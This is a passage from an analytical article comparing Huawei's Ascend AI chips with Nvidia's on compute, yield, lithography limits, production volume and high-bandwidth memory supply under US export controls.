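Its AI chips have a similar handicap. The Ascend 910C joins two dies and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 36% of the figure for Nvidia's B200. In September 2025, Huawei promised the Ascend 950PR for early 2026, with 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second against the B200's 4,500 trillion. Even the Ascend 970, planned for the end of 2028, is supposed to reach only 4,000 trillion, so if Huawei keeps to its plan, its best chip then will still be slower by this measure than the B200,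 which Nvidia introduced in 2024.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack while using 3.9 times as much power, or about 2.3 times as much for the same computing. This is reasonable where electricity is plentiful, but the system also needs over five times as many processors, which is a problem when they are scarce.

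Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes a yield of around 60% for Blackwell dies at TSMC. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Huawei's has probably changed since. A low yield matters more at SMIC than it would at TSMC, because SMIC has so little advanced capacity. SMIC's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.5 billion, against TSMC's $33.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of SMIC's revenue came from older processes.

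Huawei is also far behind Nvidia in volume. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. If each die performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, together they would provide 640 million trillion. Nvidia's expected 780,000 CoWoS wafers, at a conservative ten B200-class processors per wafer, would provide more than 27 times as much. This compares a plan with a forecast, but reasonable changes to the assumptions would not close the gap.

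Huawei seems to be held back less by chip design than by difficulty getting a better process and enough working chips. Nvidia's A100, made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on one die. Each of the two dies in Huawei's 910C performs about 400 trillion, so Huawei can evidently design a competitive chip for a 7-nanometer process.

Export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and they also keep EUV scanners out of China, so SMIC has to use older scanners with 193-nanometer light and a numerical aperture of 1.35. With the k₁ of 0.32 used earlier, these can print a half-pitch as small as about 46 nanometers in one exposure, compared with 13 for EUV. The finest wires on a typical 7-nanometer chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometers, so SMIC has to form them in several steps. TSMC's first 7-nanometer process also did without EUV, but each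 step adds cost and another chance of a defect, and denser processes need more steps.

Memory also limits Huawei's chip production, and even unlimited wafers from TSMC would not have removed that limit. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since depended on stockpiles and Chinese production. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for only about 250,000 chips.

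Not all of Huawei's recent AI chips came from SMIC, which further complicates the comparison. TSMC unknowingly made a large number of Ascend dies for an intermediary before it stopped the shipments in 2024, and TechInsights later found TSMC-made dies in several samples of the 910C. Huawei's sales therefore overstate what it could have done with SMIC alone. They are also weak evidence of how its chips would fare against Nvidia's in an open market, since export controls and pressure from Beijing have limited what Chinese customers can buy.

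Huawei's experience shows that a designer with ample money, skilled engineers and a protected market can still fall years behind without modern manufacturing. We can't infer from it how much AMD, Google or Amazon loses by getting fewer wafers than Nvidia or getting them later, because all three can still use TSMC's best processes and buy memory from the leading suppliers.
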